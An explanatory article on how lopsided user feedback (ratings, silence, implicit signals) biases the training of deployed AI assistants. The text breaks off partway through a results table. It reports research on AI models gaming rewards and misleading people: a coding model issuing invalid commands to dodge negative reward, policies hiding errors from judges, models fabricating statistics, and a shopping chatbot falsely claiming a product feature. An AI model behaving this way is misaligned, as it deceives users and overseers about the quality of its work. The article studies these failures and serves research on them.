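# Praise, complaint and silence: how lopsided user feedback shapes the training of deployed AI models

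## What is deployment feedback, and how does it reach training?

Deployment feedback is any signal about an AI model's answers that comes from people using the model in a live product. Examples include a thumbs-up and a user's return the next day. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants collect many such signals, and some train their models on them. The signals are lopsided, and training can build their slants into the model. Users leave most answers unrated, those who do rate are not a random sample, nobody complains about a mistake they haven't noticed, and many people reward an answer for agreeing with them.

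Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter demanding her deposit back. The draft is courteous and well organised, but it gives the landlord thirty days to pay when the law where she lives allows fourteen. She might click the thumbs-up or add a heart, or click the thumbs-down and write that the letter sounds timid. She might also give no rating and instead reword her request to ask for something firmer, copy the text and return the next day with a question about her car, or just leave. The company can record all of these actions, but none of them reveals the wrong deadline, because she does not know that it is wrong. A subtle error is a mistake or omission like this one, which the user is unlikely to notice when giving feedback.

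Thumb ratings, heart reactions and written complaints are explicit feedback, because the user judges the answer on purpose. Rephrased questions, copied text and return visits are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement. Usage varies, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call the heart reactions on Meta's assistant implicit, though a user has to press and hold a message to leave one. Their list of possible signals also includes whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. Implicit signals are plentiful, but developers have to interpret them and can get this wrong. If the tenant copies the letter and leaves, she may be satisfied, or she may have given up on the chatbot and decided to rewrite the letter herself.

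Silence, meaning no explicit feedback on an answer, is by far the most common outcome. It distorts the feedback when the response rate, the share of answers of a given kind on which users leave explicit feedback, depends on how good the answer is. It would do little harm if users rated a small random sample of answers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are good and 100 are bad, and that users rate 1% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, always correctly. The developer receives nine thumbs-up and five thumbs-down, and would conclude that more than a third of the answers are bad when only a tenth are. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

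### How a judgement changes a model

Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, and developers use a set of reward signals to rate them, then update the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

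The thing that changes is the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Before training, the policy might produce a courteous letter in six attempts out of ten and a blunt one in one attempt out of ten. If the reward favours blunt letters, those proportions shift. Optimisation pressure is how far training pushes the policy from its starting point towards answers that score highly. Developers commonly restrain it with a penalty, so that training maximises something like

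average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy),

where a small β lets the policy travel a long way in pursuit of reward.

People cannot rate every answer that reinforcement learning generates, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts a human judgement and supplies the score in its place. The usual teachers of a reward model are annotators, people paid to judge answers under written guidelines. An annotator typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model then learns a score r for each answer such that

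P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that the annotator will prefer A about 88% of the time.

Users rarely supply such pairs. The tenant saw and rated only one letter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the standard method therefore does not apply directly to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A developer can instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer will earn a thumbs-up, or use an algorithm designed for single answers labelled good or bad. When an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, the choice can only reflect a difference between the answers. A single rating also reflects the topic, the user and the occasion, and a classifier may learn to predict those influences.

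### Why developers want users' judgements

An annotator has to judge every item in a queue, while the tenant has no guidelines, doesn't have to rate anything, and wants her money back. She also knows things no annotator could, such as whether a polite letter has already failed. But an annotator's instructions can require looking up the deadline.

The most obvious reason to train on user feedback is cost. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, estimate that the conventional method takes tens of thousands of manually ranked responses per system. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback is free to the provider, and that satisfying users serves a company's commercial interests and promises answers fitted to each person. The commercial motive deserves some suspicion, since a company has reason to want a signal that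 tracks what keeps customers, whether or not it also tracks good answers. Han and colleagues argue on more principled grounds that guidelines express what researchers think a good answer is, and the public may want something else.

Training on live use also provides real tasks, so developers don't have to simulate the computer or the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, and remark that a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated user. Some older evidence supports training on live use. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, studied BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Its safety classifier, a filter for unsafe messages, scored between 80 and 94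 out of 100 on four existing test sets but only 51 on conversations from the live site. After retraining on labelled conversations from the site, it scored 98 there. The score of 51 somewhat understates the classifier's accuracy, because it had already been running on the site and any unsafe message that got through was one it had missed. Paid crowdworkers supplied the labels, so the result supports the value of users' conversations rather than their ratings.

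### Reward, filter and test

Feedback can act on a model by three routes, and a slant in the feedback does different work in each.

The most direct route is to use feedback as a reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an April 2025 update, and Han and colleagues rewarded a Meta model for answers likely to receive a heart. Cursor uses implicit feedback. According to Jackson and colleagues, the company puts a version of Composer in front of users, turns their reactions into reward signals, updates the model, checks it against a suite of tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Training this way can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without delivering what the score was meant to measure. For example, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid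 command to a software tool. The policy learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Developers can also use feedback to select training examples. They train the model to imitate answers that users liked, and may train it to avoid those they disliked. A single round can only favour answers the model already gives, but repeated rounds can move it much further from its original behaviour. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In preliminary runs, a method that alternates selection with imitation produced similar results to their main algorithm, including harmful behaviour.

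Lastly, feedback can determine which model a company releases. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the groups on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Individual ratings don't change the model's weights this way, and there are few release decisions. OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, whereas a reward signal scores every answer the model writes in training. But each release decision applies to the whole model. A company that removed thumbs ratings from its rewards but still used them to choose releases would still be selecting for whatever gets a thumbs-up.

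### Two early systems

Web search engines were learning from their users two decades ago, before chatbots did. Two systems from 2023 show the early form of this practice in conversational language models. Both systems are now historical, and their models were weak by current standards.

BlenderBot 3x was the successor that Xu and colleagues trained on the conversations from BlenderBot 3's public site. Users there could click a thumb on any message, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". Even so, more than 95% of the bot's messages drew no reaction. The researchers asked crowdworkers, three to a message, to judge a sample of messages again:

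| What the user did | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| Liked the message | 89.7% |
| Left no feedback | 82.5% |
| Marked it nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Marked it off topic | 38.4% |

The clicks clearly carried information, but they were noisy. Crowdworkers approved of more than half of the messages that users had called nonsensical. Messages that drew no feedback were nearly as good as the liked ones, so treating silence as a mild complaint is probably a mistake.

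A reward model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users agreed with unanimous crowdworker verdicts 80.7% of the time. Agreement was 88.8% for a model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels and 89.2% for the best combination of the two. The test favoured the crowdworker labels, because it was based on other crowdworkers' labels. Xu and colleagues then used feedback to sort messages, training the chat model towards good ones and away from bad ones. User ratings alone produced no significant improvement, but using a reward model to extend the labels to every message in the training data produced a large one. In the final comparison, human evaluators rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, against 85.3% for its predecessor.

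The other system came from Chai, an app on which people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine and colleagues wanted longer conversations and better retention, meaning more users still active after a set period. They trained reward models largely on implicit feedback. One label marked a reply as engaging if the user went on writing afterwards, another if the user did not press the button for a new reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest reward-model score. This filtered replies during use without changing the chatbot's own weights.

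In a thirty-day A/B test, selecting for replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. Selecting for replies that users did not ask to regenerate made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. A reward model that combined both signals raised retention by 30.3%. Two plausible readings of user behaviour therefore had noticeably different effects on the product. Neither signal measures whether the replies were true or good for the user, which an entertainment app could perhaps ignore. If the tenant took a perfect letter and left, the conversation-length label would wrongly count the letter as a failure.

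### What companies now say about it

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described a specific use of feedback in training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain of Cursor explain that a second of the company's products, a code-completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from the suggestions that programmers accept and reject. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. The data include thumbs ratings and the outputs that users accept or modify.

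Data-use policies are vaguer, but they cover more companies. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar rule for the Claude assistant. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, and may train models on it. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), if a user who has turned off activity saving submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, has trained staff review the material, and may use it to develop machine-learning technologies. Meta (2025) tells people who chat with businesses through its AI that it may use their messages and feedback to improve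 that AI. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers feedback given to Meta's AI, and that developing AI is among the stated purposes.

These policies reserve the right to train on feedback, but they do not disclose which of the three routes a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes, or how much weight it gets relative to other signals. When a user has opted out of training, rating a conversation is nearly the only way it can enter the training data, so the developer gets rated conversations from these users and almost no unrated ones. Data from business customers is even scarcer, because OpenAI does not train on it by default and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes enterprise accounts altogether.

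### Where the signal is uneven

Users who give feedback differ from those who stay silent, and whether they respond may depend on whether the answer was good or bad. Users can report only what they notice, so subtle errors pass as successes. They may praise agreement or warmth, and a model that learns from such praise drifts towards sycophancy, which means affirming users' views or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Silence is ambiguous, and the trained model will differ depending on whether the developer codes it as disapproval, approval or missing data. Training then amplifies these distortions, because optimisation moves the model towards whatever scores highly, even if users only slightly preferred it.

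## Which users respond, and is praise or complaint over-represented?

When an assistant collects more thumbs-down than thumbs-up, it may be a bad assistant, or it may be a good one whose unhappy users click more. A small model keeps these explanations apart. Let q be the true share of good answers, r_pos the response rate on good answers and r_neg the response rate on bad ones, and assume for the moment that anyone who clicks picks the right thumb. Then

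share of thumbs-up among clicks = q·r_pos / (q·r_pos + (1 − q)·r_neg).

Suppose an assistant gives good answers 80% of the time. If users rate 1% of its good answers and 4% of its bad ones, every 1,000 answers receive 8 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down. The thumbs-up share is then 50%, which over-represents complaint. If the two rates were swapped, the same 1,000 answers would receive 32 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, a share of 94%, which over-represents praise.

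The arithmetic is simpler in odds:

odds of a thumbs-up among clicks = q/(1 − q) × r_pos/r_neg.

The true odds here are 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 1/4 gives even odds, and multiplying them by 4 gives 16 to 1. Only the ratio of the two response rates distorts the result. If users rated good and bad answers equally often, the share would be right on average, whether they rated one answer in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

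### Click counts cannot recover quality

A developer cannot observe q or either response rate. What a developer can count is the share of all answers that earned a thumbs-up, which is q·r_pos, and the share that earned a thumbs-down, which is (1 − q)·r_neg. As Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, that leaves two equations with three unknowns. Suppose that 100,000 answers have drawn 800 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down. Any of these assistants would produce those counts:

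| True share of good answers | Response rate on good answers | Response rate on bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 16% |

With another million answers, we could measure the click rates more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row is right. The counts alone only place q between 0.8% and 99.2%, because the silent answers could all be bad or all be good.

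A lopsided count is also weak evidence of whether praise or complaint is over-represented. Morandi and Viswanathan consider a product with two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up. If between 30% and 70% of its answers are good, the response rate on bad answers could be anything from 0.9 to 4.7 times the rate on good ones. At the low end of that range, users are no more likely to complain about a bad answer than to praise a good one, and complaints outnumber praise because most answers are bad. Choosing between these possibilities requires information beyond the clicks. Annotators can judge a random sample of all answers, including those that received no feedback, or researchers can use a statistical estimator that relies on an assumption about the response rates.

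Comparisons between two versions of a model are more reliable. If both response rates stay the same from one version to the next, their ratio cancels out, and the better version gets the higher thumbs-up share. But a new version can change the response rates too. In the earlier example, 80% of the assistant's answers were good, and users rated 1% of the good answers and 4% of the bad ones. If a warmer tone leads users to rate 1.5% of the good answers instead, the thumbs-up share rises from 50% to 60%, and an A/B test would count that as an improvement even though the share of good answers hasn't changed.

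### Published response rates

Developers' published feedback rates differ by more than a factor of ten. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) covers two sizes of Meta's research chatbot soon after launch, and Xu and colleagues cover the same public site from August to November 2022. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examines Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. Han and colleagues report the figure for Meta AI, the company's consumer chatbot, which counts only hearts.

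| Product | Answers with positive click | Answers with negative click | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, smaller model | 3.4% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| BlenderBot 3, larger model | 4.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| BlenderBot 3 site, August–November 2022 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Cider Chat | – | – | 0.6% |
| Meta AI (hearts) | 0.1% | – | – |

The setting probably explains much of the spread. BlenderBot was a public experiment, and its visitors may have come partly to judge it. Cider Chat's users had work to do, and they wrote about 97 messages each but left about 200 ratings in all, or roughly one for every two people.

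Many users give feedback at least once, even though clicks are rare. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 users, of whom 400 had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point and 152 had written a comment. Of the 78 people who explained why they had not left feedback, 27 did not know that they could. People who agree to answer questions about feedback may be readier than most to give it, so the survey may overstate how many users do. On the BlenderBot site, Xu and colleagues recorded at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down from 31% of users.

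Some users rate answers far more often than others, so their tastes count for more. If a tenth of users rate 5% of their answers and everyone else rates 0.5%, that tenth supplies just over half of all ratings. If the frequent raters like long answers or emoji, a reward model trained on the ratings will score answers with those features higher. This skew can exist even when every rater is accurate and equally likely to rate good and bad answers.

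### Which way does the imbalance run?

The BlenderBot site seems to have over-represented complaint, even though it collected more thumbs-up than thumbs-down. Crowdworkers judged silent messages as well as rated ones, which allows a rough estimate of how often users responded to good and bad messages. Weighting the crowdworkers' approval rates for silent, liked and disliked messages by the size of each group suggests that about 82% of all messages were good. (This assumes that crowdworkers would have approved of half the messages in two small categories of complaint, "inappropriate" and "other".) Users rated about 4% of the good messages and about 8% of the bad ones.

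By that estimate, users were twice as likely to rate a bad message as a good one. About 70% of the messages they rated were good, compared with 82% of all messages. Only about 54% of the ratings were thumbs-up, largely because users often gave a thumbs-down to messages that crowdworkers thought were fine. The ratings therefore understated quality both because users rated bad messages more often and because they judged messages more harshly than crowdworkers did. The simple formula leaves out the second effect because it assumes the ratings are accurate. Perhaps the users were right and the crowdworkers too lenient, since only the users knew what they had wanted.

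Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, assume that dissatisfied users respond more than satisfied ones, typically at a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, which is close to the BlenderBot estimate. They also cite a deployed system in which 34% of feedback was positive, while quality was estimated at 83% after correcting for selection. If unequal response rates explained that whole gap, users would have responded to bad answers at more than nine times the rate for good ones. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote and the 83% depends on the correction method.

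The two researchers also ran a simulation. They took a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer, counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as good, and simulated users who left feedback on only some of the answers. About 62% of the answers were good, but when the simulated users were up to ten times as likely to respond to a bad answer as to a good one, only 26% of the feedback was positive. When the response rate varied by topic but not by quality, the feedback differed from the true figure by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers chose the direction of the bias, so the simulation can't show that real users behave this way. It does suggest that developers should worry more about response rates that vary with quality than about rates that vary with topic.

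The mix of rated conversations can also shift over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Anthropic's data, sampling over 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, to look for conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The share of such conversations rose over the period, but the researchers could not attribute the rise to any single cause. They warn that rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones, and that better models may draw fewer complaints about basic failures, which would increase the share of everything else in the sample. For example, if 50 of 1,000 rated conversations concern emotional dependence and improvements to the model eliminate 400 complaints about broken code, the share concerning dependence rises from 5% to more than 8%, even though there are still only 50 of them.

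### Evidence from online markets

Online marketplaces had lopsided feedback long before chatbots did, and on eBay praise was over-represented. More than 99% of eBay ratings were positive when Dellarocas and Wood (2008) studied them in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*. Because buyers and sellers could rate each other, the researchers could use the trades in which one or both stayed silent to estimate how many trades overall had gone badly. They concluded that satisfied traders were more likely to leave feedback than dissatisfied ones, which made trading on the site look safer than it was.

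Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used buyers' silence to measure the quality of eBay sellers. They divided each seller's number of positive ratings by their total number of transactions, so each silent buyer lowered the score. Buyers who dealt with low-scoring sellers were less likely to return to eBay, even though few of them had complained.

In *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009) describe a different pattern for product reviews, with many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings and little in between. They give two reasons: people mostly buy things they expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions seldom write reviews.

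The J shape probably carries over to chat in part. People who dislike an assistant stop using it, much as people who dislike a product don't buy it, and a thumb button has no middle setting, so users with lukewarm opinions have little reason to press it. The eBay result transfers less well. Until 2008, eBay sellers could answer a bad rating with a bad rating of the buyer, which gave unhappy buyers a good reason to keep quiet, but a chatbot can't retaliate. Chat users can also complain without touching the button, by typing a correction and trying again. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in users' own words in 454 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another, far above any published rate for thumbs.

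The eBay rule that silence counts against the seller would also have failed on the BlenderBot site, where messages that received no feedback were nearly as good as liked ones. And a buyer generally knows when a parcel has not arrived, whereas the tenant with the wrong deadline in her letter does not know that anything is wrong. The eBay case is still a reason not to assume that feedback is skewed in a particular direction. Unequal response hid bad trades on eBay but apparently over-represented bad messages on BlenderBot, so a developer has to measure which is happening in each product.

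### What prompts a click

For training, a constant imbalance between praise and complaint is less serious than it looks. Suppose that a developer trains a classifier on rated answers to predict which will get a thumbs-up. For any given answer, the classifier learns

log-odds of a thumbs-up = log-odds that the answer is good + log(r_pos/r_neg).

If the last term is the same for every answer, it shifts all scores equally without changing their order, and the policy would still learn to prefer better answers. But if response rates depend on the kind of answer, the reward model learns what draws clicks as well as what is good.

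When silence is counted as the absence of praise, r_pos is the only response rate that affects the reward model. Han and colleagues trained their heart model this way, labelling each message as hearted or not. In the simple model, such a score estimates the chance that an answer is good multiplied by r_pos, the chance that a user who likes it will click. An answer with a 90% chance of being good and a 0.5% response rate scores 0.45%. A cheerful farewell with a 60% chance of being good and a 1% response rate scores higher, at 0.6%.

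In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe four patterns of this sort. They worked on Meta's AI characters, personas that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and trained classifiers to predict whether a reply would draw a thumbs-up or another user signal. In a small study, the thumbs-up classifier largely agreed with their reward model, which was trained on annotator data, about which versions of the chatbot were better. But they concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a policy could exploit the patterns. They don't report how large each pattern is, and people chatting with a character for fun may click differently from people at work.

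Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then click it once they have a concrete answer. Only the answer gets credit, even if the question made it possible. A reward model trained on such clicks therefore prefers wordy replies over clarifying questions. In the tenant's case, the most useful first reply would have been to ask where she lives, because the legal deadline depends on it. She would have had little reason to give that question a thumbs-up, and a policy trained on clicks like hers would learn to guess instead of asking.

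Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where people say thank you and good night and the chatbot replies in kind. The user may be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the click attaches to one message, which is often little more than a pleasantry. Nie and colleagues say that this pattern reproduces the sycophancy problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT, since the reward model learns to associate flattery with success.

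Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in hearts on Meta AI. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, and hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bonded with the AI. Users seldom react warmly to refusals, even valid ones, so the heart model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Both teams were at Meta, but they studied different products and buttons, which makes the pattern more credible.

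The ratio of praise to complaint also varies with what people are doing. Nie and colleagues contrast romantic role-play with image generation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of ratings in romantic role-play and 50% in image generation are thumbs-up, with equally many ratings from each. A classifier that recognised only the activity would score a randomly chosen liked reply above a randomly chosen disliked one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. It would be useless for choosing between two replies to the same request, which is the choice that matters in training, though a developer might take it for a decent reward model based on that figure. It could even do harm if it recognised romance from the wording of the reply, since the policy could then raise its score by flirting with users who had asked for an image.

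The mood of a conversation also affects ratings. The reward models in the *CharacterFlywheel* project gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction in earlier turns and too little to the reply they were supposed to score. A user who has enjoyed the last ten messages may give a mediocre eleventh a thumbs-up, while an irritated user may give a good correction a thumbs-down. If a developer uses the scores to pick examples for the model to imitate, they will favour replies from conversations that were already going well and miss good recoveries from bad ones.

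## Which errors do users fail to report?

A click records how good an answer seemed to one person at the moment of clicking, but the formula for the thumbs-up share treated every click as a correct rating. If the tenant rates her letter when it appears on the screen, she has not yet posted it or had a reply from the landlord.

Users catch some errors at once, such as the wrong name for their landlord. Others, such as a wrong deadline, take expertise to catch, and people often ask a chatbot about a subject because they lack that expertise. Omissions can be even harder to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command for deleting inactive accounts. If the answer leaves out the condition "inactive", the command reads just as smoothly but deletes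 every account. A database engineer would spot the gap on reading it, but most other people would find out only after running the command, when they may already have rated the answer or closed the chat.

Errors that users discover late are unlikely to reach the developer. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people correct chatbots, participants mostly reacted to the latest reply and seldom sustained their feedback. Many people also judge whether an answer is wrong by its surface. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements, and more than half of those had recognised them by poor content quality. Anyone who relies on that cue will miss a well-written falsehood. Another 14% did not know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One participant said, "I haven't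 noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

### A worse model with better ratings

Suppose model A makes errors in 10% of its answers, all visible to the user. Model B makes visible errors in 4% of its answers and hidden errors in another 12%, so it is wrong 16% of the time. Each model writes 10,000 answers, and users rate 1% of the answers that look good to them and 4% of those that look bad.

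| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 9,000 | 8,400 |
| Answers with a visible error | 1,000 | 400 |
| Answers with a hidden error | 0 | 1,200 |
| Thumbs-up | 90 | 96 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 16 |
| Thumbs-up share | 69% | 86% |

A developer who chose by ratings would release B. Correcting for unequal response rates would not help. Even if the developer knew that users rate 1% of answers that look good and 4% of answers that look bad, the corrected figures would be 90% for A and 96% for B, which are the shares of answers that *looked* good. Implicit feedback also misses hidden errors.

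In this example, training on such ratings would reward hiding an error from users just as much as correcting it, since either change makes a bad-looking answer look good. If hiding errors is easier than correcting them, we should expect training to produce some answers with hidden errors.

### What training does when the judge sees only part

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this worry mathematically. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training against a reward model, when the person judging sees only part of what happened. One of its examples is ChatGPT's web browsing, where users can rate an answer thumbs up or down without seeing the pages the model read.

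In the theory, each course of events s has a true value G(s). The judge sees only some observation of it, forms a belief about which events could lie behind that observation, and scores the average value under that belief. Call this the apparent value, G_obs(s). Standard training then pushes the policy towards the highest average apparent value. Judges can go wrong in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

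underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Lang and colleagues define one failure involving overestimation and one involving underestimation, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's, so it looks better partly because the judge overestimates it more. A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true value are both lower, so it gives up some real value to make its good work visible. Neither definition requires any intention on the model's part.

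Their main theorem compares the truly best policy with the one that looks best to the judge. If these differ, and if the same events always produce the same observation, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. By the definitions above,

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

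The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy.

Which of the two failures arises depends on what the user assumes about the behaviour they can't see. Suppose an assistant installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. If the log is blank, the user thinks the assistant either skipped the step or hid a failure. With invented numbers, say the user values a skipped step at 0, a reported failure at −10 and a hidden failure at −12, because a hidden failure takes longer to discover. A user who sees a blank log and gives probability p to a hidden failure will value the log at −12p. This is better than the value of a reported failure whenever 12p is less than 10, so training will favour hiding failures unless the user is at least 83%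 sure that a blank log conceals one. Most people installing software are probably not that suspicious.

Too much suspicion from users causes overjustification. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the user suspects that the assistant skipped the step. The policy then learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read. By the same reasoning, a trusting tenant rewards a confidently stated deadline that nobody checked. A very suspicious tenant might reward a page of citations even though she wanted a letter.

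The theory assumes a single judge with fixed values who weighs probabilities consistently, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic. They also note that the problem would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because such a judge could give correct feedback on average without looking at the answer. Chatbot users are far from meeting these conditions.

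One possible fix is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge believes about unseen events, so that it can account for those beliefs. In four small test cases, ordinary training never found the best policy. The adjusted version found it in three, though the researchers considered one of those successes lucky. In the fourth, the judge's choices fit more than one set of values, and the policy still hid errors. A developer would also need to know what each user believes about things the user can't see, which seems very difficult for a public chatbot.

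### Evidence from human evaluators

In the best-known experiment on this question, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both far weaker than current ones, and asked people to judge output from before and after the training. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

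The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

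| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific evaluations | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators approved more outputs because the wrong ones had become more convincing. The trained reading model made up statistics that evaluators believed, and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests,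 though it usually failed the evaluators' first test.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in the reading task, the training software had cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it because it did not see the passage at all. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

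Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training using a newer model and the Chatbot Arena reward, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the other two set-ups. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' reply that people with little time cannot check a long document either, and that popular training software often truncates text.

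The original effect sizes seem too high for ordinary training with paid annotators, where a competent developer would supply the passage. But Chandna and colleagues accept that training on deployment feedback has given production systems an incentive to mislead. Users often judge an answer with no source to check it against, much as the reward model did. The repeat experiment restored the passage to both the policy and the reward model, so it didn't test the case that matters most for a chatbot, in which the policy has the facts but the judge doesn't.

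### Ratings given after the consequences

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a full table of three products, but the shopper cannot. The shopper asks questions, decides whether to buy a product, and rates the service. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1. The utility of a suitable purchase is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product has a utility of 1.

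The researchers trained small Llama models on the preferences of simulated shoppers. When the shoppers judged the conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell. One model finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71, which means at least 71% of its shoppers bought a product without the feature they needed. The model had learned to tell them the feature was there. It had the correct table throughout, so missing information cannot explain this result, though it might explain the earlier one.

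Liang and colleagues addressed this by delaying the shopper's feedback, a method they call hindsight simulation. After the purchase, a second language model simulated what happened next, for example that the television turned out not to support 8K, and the shopper gave feedback with that knowledge. With this method, the same starting model finished with a utility of +0.18. The method works because the chatbot's exaggerations can raise a shopper's expectations but don't change the simulated outcome. When the simulator was only as capable as the chatbot, utility still rose to +0.12.

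Two hundred people then tried the chatbots, half using a version trained on immediate judgements and half using one trained with hindsight. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
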